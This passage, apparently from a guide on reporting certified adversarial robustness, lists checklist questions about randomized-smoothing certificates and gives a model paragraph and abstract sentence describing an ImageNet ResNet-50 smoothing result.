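4. Which function does the proof cover, and do users receive the output of that function? The proof may concern a vote, a surrogate or a random network, and may assume exact arithmetic.
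5. What happens if someone repeats the procedure on the same input? If a false certificate can disappear, the probability is over noise. If it always returns, the probability is over inputs, calibration data or training data.
6. Does a probability for all inputs appear in a sentence about certified inputs only? If so, divide the failure probability by the share of inputs with a certificate.
7. Do the certificate, the attack and the rival method use the same distance and the same limit?
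8. Does the proof assume something about the attack, and can anyone check it?
9. Did the researchers choose the network, noise level or radius after seeing the test results?
10. Does the number in the abstract match the table?

### A model paragraph

Here is the ImageNet result written so that it passes these checks, with counts rounded from the published percentages:

The classifier is a majority vote of a ResNet-50 network over copies of a photograph with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.25. The test set is 500 photographs, every hundredth one in the ImageNet validation set. Without an attack, the vote is correct on 335 (67%). On 245 (49%), the vote is correct and CERTIFY certifies that no change of Euclidean length below 0.5 alters it, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. CERTIFY uses 100 copies to choose the label and 100,000 to bound its vote share. Each run has at most a 0.1%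 chance, over its noise, of issuing a false certificate. If the 500 photographs are equivalent to a random sample, the adversarial risk at this radius is at most 55.9%, with 95% confidence over the photographs and the noise. This bound allows for the choice among three noise levels. It does not guarantee the result on any particular new photograph, which needs its own run of CERTIFY (about 110 seconds on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card). The certificates assume exact arithmetic and cover the vote over infinitely many copies, so a vote over a few copies may abstain.

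An abstract can give the main result in one sentence:

> For 245 of 500 ImageNet photographs, the smoothed classifier's label is correct and certified to stay the same under every change of Euclidean length below 0.5. For each photograph, the probability that random sampling of the smoothing noise produces a false certificate is at most 0.1%.
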